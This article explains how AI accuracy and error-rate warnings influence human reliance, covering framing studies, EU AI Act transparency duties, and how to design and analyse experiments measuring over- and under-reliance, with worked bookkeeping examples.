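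Readers don't have to do that calculation with "5 in 100 answers are wrong", so this wording probably improves less on "5%". *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023) tested frequency wording in an AI setting. People chose between two investment models. One gave men and women equal returns, and the other had higher average returns but favoured one gender. The researchers expected frequencies to make the inequality more obvious. About 200 people read eight versions of the text, and the wording made very little difference to their choices. The task was to compare returns, so the result is only indirect evidence about error rates.

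A notice can also give a count and a percentage together. In the lie-detection experiment in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), some participants learned that the AI had been right in "one of the five sets", or 20%. Everyone who received accuracy information got both, so the experiment can't show whether combining them helps. An accuracy figure is also hard to interpret on its own. Random guessing would have beaten 20% in this experiment, but 20% could be impressive in a harder task. Stating how well people do without the AI would let readers judge whether using it is an improvement.

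### When errors cluster

An overall error rate is a good guide only for users with a typical mix of tasks. Suppose the tax assistant got 50 of 1,000 test questions wrong: 18 of the 900 about UK income and 32 of the 100 about foreign income. Its overall error rate is 5%, but an adviser whose clients all work abroad would see a rate of 32%.

If a check takes 10 minutes and an uncaught error takes 100 minutes to repair, checking saves time only when the error rate is above 10%. Judging by the overall error rate of 5%, advisers should check nothing and spend 5,000 minutes on repairs for every 1,000 answers. Checking all 1,000 would take 10,000 minutes. Checking only the 100 answers about foreign income would take 1,000 minutes and leave 18 errors uncaught, for a total of 2,800 minutes. Advisers couldn't work this out from either "95% right" or "5% wrong", because both give only the overall rate.

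Dividing results into many small categories also makes each error rate less certain. If a system gets 32 of 100 test questions wrong, its true error rate could be roughly 23% to 41%. If it gets three of ten wrong, the true rate could be about 7% to 65%. A company should report error rates only for the categories it has tested well, and could list the others as untested.

### A warning on the wrong system

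Gaba and colleagues also tested the effect of false warnings. In their third experiment, 209 people chose between a fair investment model and a biased one after seeing bar charts of the returns for men and women. In some rounds, one chart carried the warning "This robot is unfair to a specific gender".

| Warning | Share choosing the fair model |
|---|---|
| None | 38.0% |
| On the biased model | 54.2% |
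| On the fair model | 25.4% |

The correct warning raised the share of people who chose the fair model by about 16 percentage points, and the false one lowered it by about 13. The chart shown with the false warning gave equal returns for men and women, but many people evidently gave more weight to the text. They had no money at stake, and the fair model earned less on average, so choosing the biased one wasn't necessarily a mistake. Still, the false warning made people less willing to entrust money to a fair model. Gaba and colleagues advise designers to use explicit bias warnings only after extensive consultation with the people affected.

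An AI company can create the same mismatch by leaving a warning unchanged after an update. If the tax assistant's error rate on foreign income falls from 32% to 3%, advisers who still follow the old warning will spend 1,000 minutes checking 100 answers to prevent 300 minutes of repairs. They may also reject correct answers. The company therefore needs to give each warning a version number and review it whenever the system changes.

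### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to disclose how accurate those systems are. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who can get a loan, but it doesn't list drafting office emails.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to include its expected accuracy, the metrics used and any foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. The instructions must also cover the system's limitations and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. Article 15 also requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions. A high error rate on one kind of task seems to be a circumstance that affects accuracy, so an overall figure alone may not be enough.

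The instructions for use required by the EU AI Act are for deployers, the organisations or people who use a system under their own authority, so a loan officer at a bank may never see the accuracy figure in them. Under Article 14, providers must enable the people who oversee the system to understand its capacities and limitations, to override its output and to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on that output. Article 14 doesn't mention the opposite risk of rejecting good output.

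The three articles refer to accuracy, which may lead providers to write "95% accurate", but they don't prescribe a frame or stop a provider from adding the error rate. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, come closer to a rule on wording. Recital 74 urges providers to communicate performance clearly and without misleading statements, and Recital 72 recommends examples of a system's limitations where appropriate. By that standard, "95% accurate" could be misleading in a product sold to advisers who handle only foreign income.

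These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the start date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products under Annex I. The transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. They require providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but the Commission's summary of them does not mention a duty to state the system's accuracy.

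Providers also lack detailed guidance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025) attributes much of the difficulty to the variety of systems that the same accuracy and transparency rules must cover. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on providers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of over-reliance. For example, a hospital that gives nurses 20 seconds per dose can cause over-reliance even if the provider's instructions are well worded.

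### Is it right to steer users by wording?

Any way of writing a notice influences its readers. An accuracy figure makes a system look better than an error figure does, giving both still means putting one first, and giving neither leaves people with whatever they already believe. Defenders of steering conclude that, since no wording is neutral, writers should choose the one that serves users best. For the medication lookup, that might be the error figure, because it is true, doesn't restrict what users can do, and may prevent a wrong dose.

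Critics reply that even if any wording influences users, that doesn't justify choosing the wording in order to influence them. If a hospital chooses "1% wrong" because it sounds more alarming than "99% right", it is relying on a reaction that it believes has no basis in the facts. Nurses who check the AI's output because the wording alarmed them haven't weighed the harm of an error against the minute it takes to check. The hospital has bypassed their judgement, and they can hardly object to an influence they don't notice.

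If readers treat the choice of frame as information, they are using their judgement, which weakens the critics' point but also creates a problem for the defenders. Nurses may infer from an error figure that the lookup is worse than most, when the hospital chose that figure only to make them check. The warning would then give them a false impression even though it is accurate. Some weather forecasters go further and overstate small chances of rain so that people take precautions. Framing doesn't change the number, but it can also make people overestimate the risk.

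Who chooses the wording also matters. Erlei and colleagues note that AI providers generally have an incentive to reveal favourable information and hide the rest. A vendor that earns more when people use its product more often benefits from an accuracy frame, and can defend it as a remedy for under-reliance. That defence may be sincere, but outsiders can't assess it without data on how people use the system. A hospital has less reason to favour the accuracy figure, because it bears some of the consequences of wrong doses.

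Much of this conflict disappears when a notice is long enough to include reasons. "Of 100 doses, 99 are right and 1 is wrong. Confirming a dose in the formulary takes about a minute" gives nurses most of what they need to decide for themselves whether to check. If the screen fits only five words, the hospital has to choose one framing, but it can at least publish its reasons where staff can read and dispute them.

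## Testing a warning before and after release

A company choosing between two wordings for a warning has to find out which one leads its users to make better decisions. It can compare them in an experiment before release, then follow users in the product for several weeks.

### Setting up the experiment

Suppose an assistant tells bookkeepers whether an expense is tax-deductible, and 20% of its answers are wrong. A sound comparison of the warnings "20% of answers are wrong" and "80% of answers are right" takes seven steps.

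1. Write the two versions and check that they are equivalent in figures, scope, length and prominence.
2. Assign bookkeepers at random to four groups. Two groups see a warning, the third uses the assistant without one, and the fourth works alone, which shows how well bookkeepers do without AI.
3. Use the assistant's real answers, with right and wrong ones in the proportion that the warning states. Invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that seven had used a simulated AI.
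4. Ask for an answer before showing the AI's, then let people revise it. If the first answer already matches the AI's, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the AI, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. Because answering first may make people more critical than ordinary users, the company can let half of each group skip this step and compare the results.
5. Pay for correct final answers. *Adjust for Trust* paid participants 10 cents for each one. Every group needs the same payment described in the same words, because a bonus that shrinks with each mistake is itself a loss frame.
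6. After the last question, ask what the warning stated. An earlier question would remind people of it. Those who answer wrongly should stay in the main analysis, since real users overlook warnings too. People who saw no warning can't fail this check, so excluding those who do would leave the warned groups more attentive than the others.
7. Preregister the analysis, which means publishing the plan before collecting data. The plan should name one main outcome, the direct comparison between the two frames, and the smallest difference worth acting on.

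A preregistered experiment may not clearly answer the question about frames. Vicente and Matute preregistered their first experiment, but their firmest prediction was that the error figure would reduce mistakes compared with no figure, and they wrote that their predictions for the accuracy figure were less clear. Anthis and colleagues were more specific about size, setting a margin of 5 cents in advance for their comparison of the effects of error number and task difficulty. They based the margin on pilot data and on what difference would matter in practice.

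### Measuring reliance

The following made-up results cover 100 yes-or-no questions in each of the three groups that use the assistant. They include two warnings, one mild and one strong. The assistant answers 80 of the questions correctly, and the bookkeepers' first answers are correct on 60.

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | No warning | Mild warning | Strong warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
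| Right | Right | Right | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 24 | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Two further patterns are possible, in which people abandon an answer that the AI agrees with, but they are rare. These counts are enough to calculate the usual measures:

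| Measure | Formula | No warning | Mild warning | Strong warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | final answers that match the AI's / all answers | 89% | 81% | 71% |
| Switch rate | switches to the AI's answer / first answers that differ from the AI's | 75% | 57% | 34% |
| Over-reliance | wrong AI answers accepted / all wrong AI answers | 85% | 65% | 55% |
| Under-reliance | right AI answers rejected / all right AI answers | 10% | 15% | 25% |
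| Correct reliance on AI | wrong first answers corrected / wrong first answers when the AI is right | 75% | 63% | 38% |
| Correct self-reliance | right first answers kept / right first answers when the AI is wrong | 25% | 58% | 75% |
| Accuracy | right final answers / all answers | 75% | 75% | 69% |

The agreement rate is the easiest measure to collect and the least informative. Without a warning, the bookkeeper had already given the same answer as the AI in 56 of the 89 matches. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the rate as a measure of agreement only. The switch rate leaves out those cases but counts a switch to a wrong answer the same as a switch to a right one.

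Researchers define over-reliance in two ways. The table counts every wrong AI answer a person ends up with, including the eight the person had also given independently. *Adjust for Trust* counts only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Over-reliance without a warning is 85% by the table's definition and 75% (9 of 12) by the paper's. A test report should state which definition it uses.

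Haduong and Smith used the paired measures, which their inventors call relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. These measures count only disagreements, so they rest on few cases. In this example, correct self-reliance depends on 12 answers out of 100, so its margin of error is wide.

For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first answer towards the AI's, as a share of the distance between the two. Septiari and Goedono used it in their audit experiments. The measure can give misleadingly large values when the first answer is close to the advice. A bookkeeper who first puts the cost of a repair at $590, sees the AI's estimate of $600 and settles on $620 gets a weight of 3. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, limited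 the weight to between −1 and 1 for this reason. Some published formulas take absolute values, so they give a move away from the advice the same weight as an equal move towards it.

Küper and colleagues' experiment shows why a company should calculate the paired measures before it writes a warning. They asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant, before and after seeing the advice of an AI that was right about 19 of them. The dermatologists corrected only 139 of their 1,384 wrong first answers when the AI was right (10%), and kept 487 of their 569 right first answers when the AI was wrong (86%). Their accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, while the AI's was 79%.

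Wrong advice misled these dermatologists 82 times in 5,352 answers, and they missed 1,245 chances to correct themselves. The researchers counted answers near the middle of the scale as wrong, so some of the missed chances may have been cases where the dermatologists were unsure. Even so, a more alarming warning could have prevented few mistakes and might have caused many.

### Fewer accepted errors without better accuracy

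In the bookkeeping example, people who see the mild warning accept 13 wrong AI answers instead of 17, but they also reject 12 right ones instead of 8, so accuracy stays at 75%. The strong warning cuts accepted wrong answers to 11 but lowers accuracy to 69%, and a company that measured only over-reliance would choose it despite the lower accuracy.

This choice is easy to make by accident. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 under-reliance.

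For yes-or-no questions, the effect on accuracy follows from the AI's error rate, p:

change in accuracy = p × fall in over-reliance − (1 − p) × rise in under-reliance

With the strong warning, over-reliance falls by 30 percentage points and under-reliance rises by 15. At an AI error rate of 20%, accuracy therefore falls by 6 points (0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 15 = −6). Each extra point of under-reliance cancels out the gain from a four-point drop in over-reliance at that error rate, and from a 19-point drop at an error rate of 5%.

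The formula also shows why a test with too many AI errors can mislead. Researchers often make half of the AI's answers wrong to get enough cases of over-reliance. If people behaved the same way in such a test, the strong warning would appear to raise accuracy by 7.5 points (0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 15). The company should therefore recalculate the result with the product's real error rate. If one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, the company should also give it more weight.

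Khanna, Wang and colleagues found a trade-off of this kind in an experiment with 257 medical students, who were paid for correct diagnoses. Adding explanations to an AI's recommendations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. With effects of that size, explanations would raise overall accuracy for any AI that is right more than about 52% of the time, and by 2.5 points for one that is right 80% of the time. A warning with the opposite effects would lower overall accuracy with the 80% AI, but would look successful if it were tested only on cases where the AI was wrong.

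The paired measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw example-based explanations corrected more of their own mistakes than people who saw feature-based ones. But they also kept fewer of their right answers than people who saw no explanation, so either result alone would have been misleading.

### The wrong amount of reliance or the wrong cases?

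People can lose accuracy by following an AI too often, too rarely, or in the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these losses by comparing real users with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the person's first answer and the AI's.

In the bookkeeping example, both answers are wrong on 8 questions, so the best possible score is 92. To reach it, a bookkeeper has to follow the AI in 32 of the 44 disagreements and no others. Guo and colleagues then work out the best score the ideal decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the real users did. The gap between 92 and that score is the reliance loss, and the gap between that score and the users' actual score is the discrimination loss.

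| | No warning | Mild warning | Strong warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which people followed the AI | 33 | 25 | 15 |
| Best possible score at that level of reliance | 91 | 85 | 75 |
| Actual score | 75 | 75 | 69 |
| Reliance loss | 1 | 7 | 17 |
| Discrimination loss | 16 | 10 | 6 |

Without a warning, bookkeepers follow the AI almost exactly as often as they should, but often in the wrong cases. They need something that helps them tell right answers from wrong ones, such as a list of the expenses the AI often misjudges, because a warning that only makes them follow the AI less can't fix this problem.

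Discrimination loss falls partly because people who rarely follow the AI have few chances to follow it in the wrong cases. Someone who never followed it would have no discrimination loss, so a lower loss does not necessarily mean better judgment about when to follow the AI. The two losses therefore need to be read together.

The example also assumes that an ideal decision-maker could always tell whose answer was right. Real questions seldom contain enough information for that, so 92 is an upper limit. Guo and colleagues calculate a more cautious limit by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group. To compare different tasks, they divide each loss by the gap between the best possible score and the higher of the AI's and the person's scores. Here that gap is 12 (92 − 80).

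Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of earlier experiments shows why it matters to separate how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. Bansal and others had suspected that explanations failed to improve people's answers to law school admission questions because people over-relied on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow it too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from following it in the wrong cases.

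In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Stating the AI's accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss than highlighting the words behind its prediction, and the reliance loss was similar. Performance figures may therefore do more than make people warier, though the experiment did not compare an accuracy frame with an error frame.

### How many people does the test need?

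Vicente and Matute's students followed the AI's wrong advice in 13% of cases in the error frame and 20% in the accuracy frame. The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.34, which combine to about 0.31. Dividing the difference by that figure gives the standardised effect, d:

d = 0.07 / 0.31 = 0.22

For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs:

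people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

With the unrounded value of d, the answer is about 310. Vicente and Matute had 64 people in one group and 52 in the other. An experiment of that size has only about a 22% chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points between the frames. It could reliably detect only a difference of about 16 points or more. The researchers reported 80% power for a small effect, but that figure applied to a combined analysis of three groups and three blocks of trials, not to the direct comparison between frames.

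| True difference in wrong answers accepted | Standardised effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 16 points | 0.51 | 60 |
| 10 points | 0.32 | 150 |
| 7 points | 0.22 | 310 |
| 5 points | 0.16 | 610 |
| 3 points | 0.10 | 1,690 |

The company should choose the row for the smallest difference that would change its decision. The 7-point difference that Vicente and Matute observed is an uncertain basis for planning, because a small experiment can easily overstate an effect.

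Asking each person more questions would do very little to reduce the number of people needed. Most of the variation in Vicente and Matute's experiment came from differences between people, since some followed the bad advice nearly every time and many never did. Even with an unlimited number of misleading samples per person, the experiment would have needed about 300 people instead of 310.

Comparing more pairs of groups also requires more people. If the company gives equal importance to all three comparisons between the error frame, the accuracy frame and no warning, and applies a standard correction for multiple comparisons, it needs about 415 people per group. This is another reason to name one main comparison in advance.

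### Common errors and how to spot them

The most tempting error is to conclude that two frames differ because only one has a statistically significant effect compared with the control group. Suppose the error frame reduces accepted mistakes by 10 points (p = 0.04) and the accuracy frame reduces them by 9 (p = 0.06). Only the first result is significant, but the frames differ by just one point. This error is easy to spot. The paper reports a p value for each frame against the control group, but the p value for one frame against the other is either missing or not significant.

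The same mistake can occur when researchers compare effects on right and wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) avoids it. Explanations improved the overall measure of appropriate reliance, and people who saw them overrode wrong advice about as often as people who didn't (38% against 40%). A direct test found no significant difference between the effects on right and wrong advice (p = 0.387), and the paper explicitly rejects the conclusion that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

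Another error is to draw conclusions about reliance from trust ratings or other questionnaire answers instead of behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's own ratings of their reliance explained only 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with the AI's advice. In Küper and colleagues' study of dermatologists, trust explained about 6% of the variation in how far the dermatologists moved towards the advice.

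Trust ratings are still worth collecting because they can help explain a result. In *Adjust for Trust*, doctors accepted 26% of wrong AI diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers asked about trust after every case, so they could compare each rating with the next decision, which a single rating at the end of a session doesn't allow.

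Some tasks, including Vicente and Matute's diagnosis task, are so easy that accuracy scores can't reveal under-reliance. The accuracy of the group working alone shows whether a task has this problem. If that group gets 99% of the questions right, people who ignore the AI lose at most one percentage point of accuracy, so even a warning that makes everyone ignore it will look harmless.

A task can also be unsuitable because the AI is much better than the participants. Guo and colleagues found that in the hotel review experiment even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the human answers. The best policy was close to always following the AI, so any warning that reduced reliance would almost certainly have lowered accuracy.

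Hypothetical stakes are harder to detect from the results. The signs are in the method: participants imagine a role, receive a flat payment and face no consequence for a wrong answer. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, for example, participants were paid £1.29 to pretend to diagnose patients for about 14 minutes. A company can find out whether stakes matter by testing the warnings with two sizes of bonus. If the bonus size changes which wording works better, neither result is a safe guide to what happens when a bookkeeper's client could be fined.

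The choice of participants raises a similar question. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study were unpaid, but they had an average of 15 years' experience and were judging the kind of image they see at work.

Finally, a single session can't show how a warning works once people are used to it. Plotting the results separately for the first and last questions gives an early hint. If the gap between the groups narrows within half an hour, it may well disappear within a month, though a steady gap doesn't prove the effect will last.

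### What two weeks with gig drivers revealed

In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) tested different descriptions of uncertainty on people whose income was at stake. They recruited 51 drivers who worked for services such as Uber and DoorDash in four American cities. A scheduling tool estimated what each driver would earn in each hour of the week and recommended when to work. The drivers used the tool on seven days within two weeks, and after each day they answered questions about their trust in it and their plans for using it the next day.

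Each driver saw one of four versions. The simplest gave average earnings for the week and for each hour. Another gave daily instead of weekly averages. A third added a low and a high estimate to each average. The last also gave this range, but described what "a driver following this schedule" would earn instead of what "you" would. The four versions presented the same forecasts in different ways, though none used an accuracy or error frame.

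Before using the tool, drivers who saw the range trusted it more than drivers who saw only weekly averages did (4.18 against 3.34 out of 5, p = 0.028). After seven days of use, the two groups' trust did not differ significantly. A company that measured trust only on the first day would have chosen the range for an advantage that may not have lasted.

Drivers who saw the cautious wording about "a driver" had the lowest daily trust but a higher reliance score than drivers who saw the simplest version (0.59 compared with 0.32, p = 0.041). The scores were adjusted for how drivers' earnings compared with the estimates and with their own expectations.

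The reliance score combines drivers' intentions with whether they stayed in the study. Drivers scored 1 for a day if they planned to use the tool at least as much the next day and also completed the next day's survey, and 0 otherwise. The score doesn't show whether they worked the recommended hours. Only 33 of the 51 drivers finished, and Chen and colleagues suggest that different dropout rates probably explain the difference in reliance. They also note that some drivers may have left instead of reporting low trust, which would make the remaining drivers look more trusting.

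Dropout can make a warning appear to change users' behaviour when it hasn't. Suppose 100 bookkeepers see a new warning. Forty of them are sceptics who check 80% of the assistant's answers, and the other 60 check 30%, so the average is 50%. If the warning drives away 20 of the sceptics and changes nobody's habits, the average among those who remain falls to 42.5%, and the warning seems to have made people check less.

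### A longer test in the product

For a live test, the company assigns each bookkeeper to one wording for the whole period, perhaps ten weeks. If colleagues see each other's screens, it should assign whole offices instead. Assigning by office requires more people because colleagues tend to behave alike. With 20 bookkeepers per office and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues, the required number nearly doubles, from 310 per wording to about 600 (310 × (1 + 19 × 0.05)).

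The company also needs to know which answers were right, and logs don't show this. Tax experts can judge a random sample of the assistant's answers and compare them with the accounts the bookkeepers submitted. The sample has to include answers the bookkeepers rejected, or the company won't detect under-reliance.

A review of 1,000 answers would find about 200 wrong ones from this assistant, but only about ten from a medication lookup with a 1% error rate, which is too few to compare two warnings. When real errors are this rare, an organisation can plant some. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes exercises that test whether people in an organisation depend too much on AI advice, and says such tests could, in theory, also cover under-reliance.

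In a hospital, planted errors should appear only in simulated cases, where no patient can receive the wrong dose. Staff should know that such drills take place, and every group should be told in the same words, because the notice is itself a kind of warning.

The results should include everyone who was assigned a wording, with a separate count of people who stop using the assistant. The company should also analyze new and experienced users separately. Several drivers in Chen and colleagues' study said that their first day or two with the tool affected how willing they were to follow it later. People who have used an assistant for a year have already formed such an impression, and a new warning may do little to change it.

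Weekly results can show whether an effect is fading, but they also tempt companies to stop the test as soon as one wording seems ahead. If two wordings work equally well and a company checks for a significant difference every week for ten weeks, it has about a 19% chance of finding one, instead of the intended 5%. The company should set the date of the main analysis in advance and stop early only for a serious rise in harmful mistakes, as defined by a rule also written in advance.

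After release, the company can keep a small random group on the other wording for several months. If the gap in reliance between the groups closes, users have probably stopped noticing the warning. Where errors are dangerous, both groups should have a warning, even though the company then can't measure how users behave without one.
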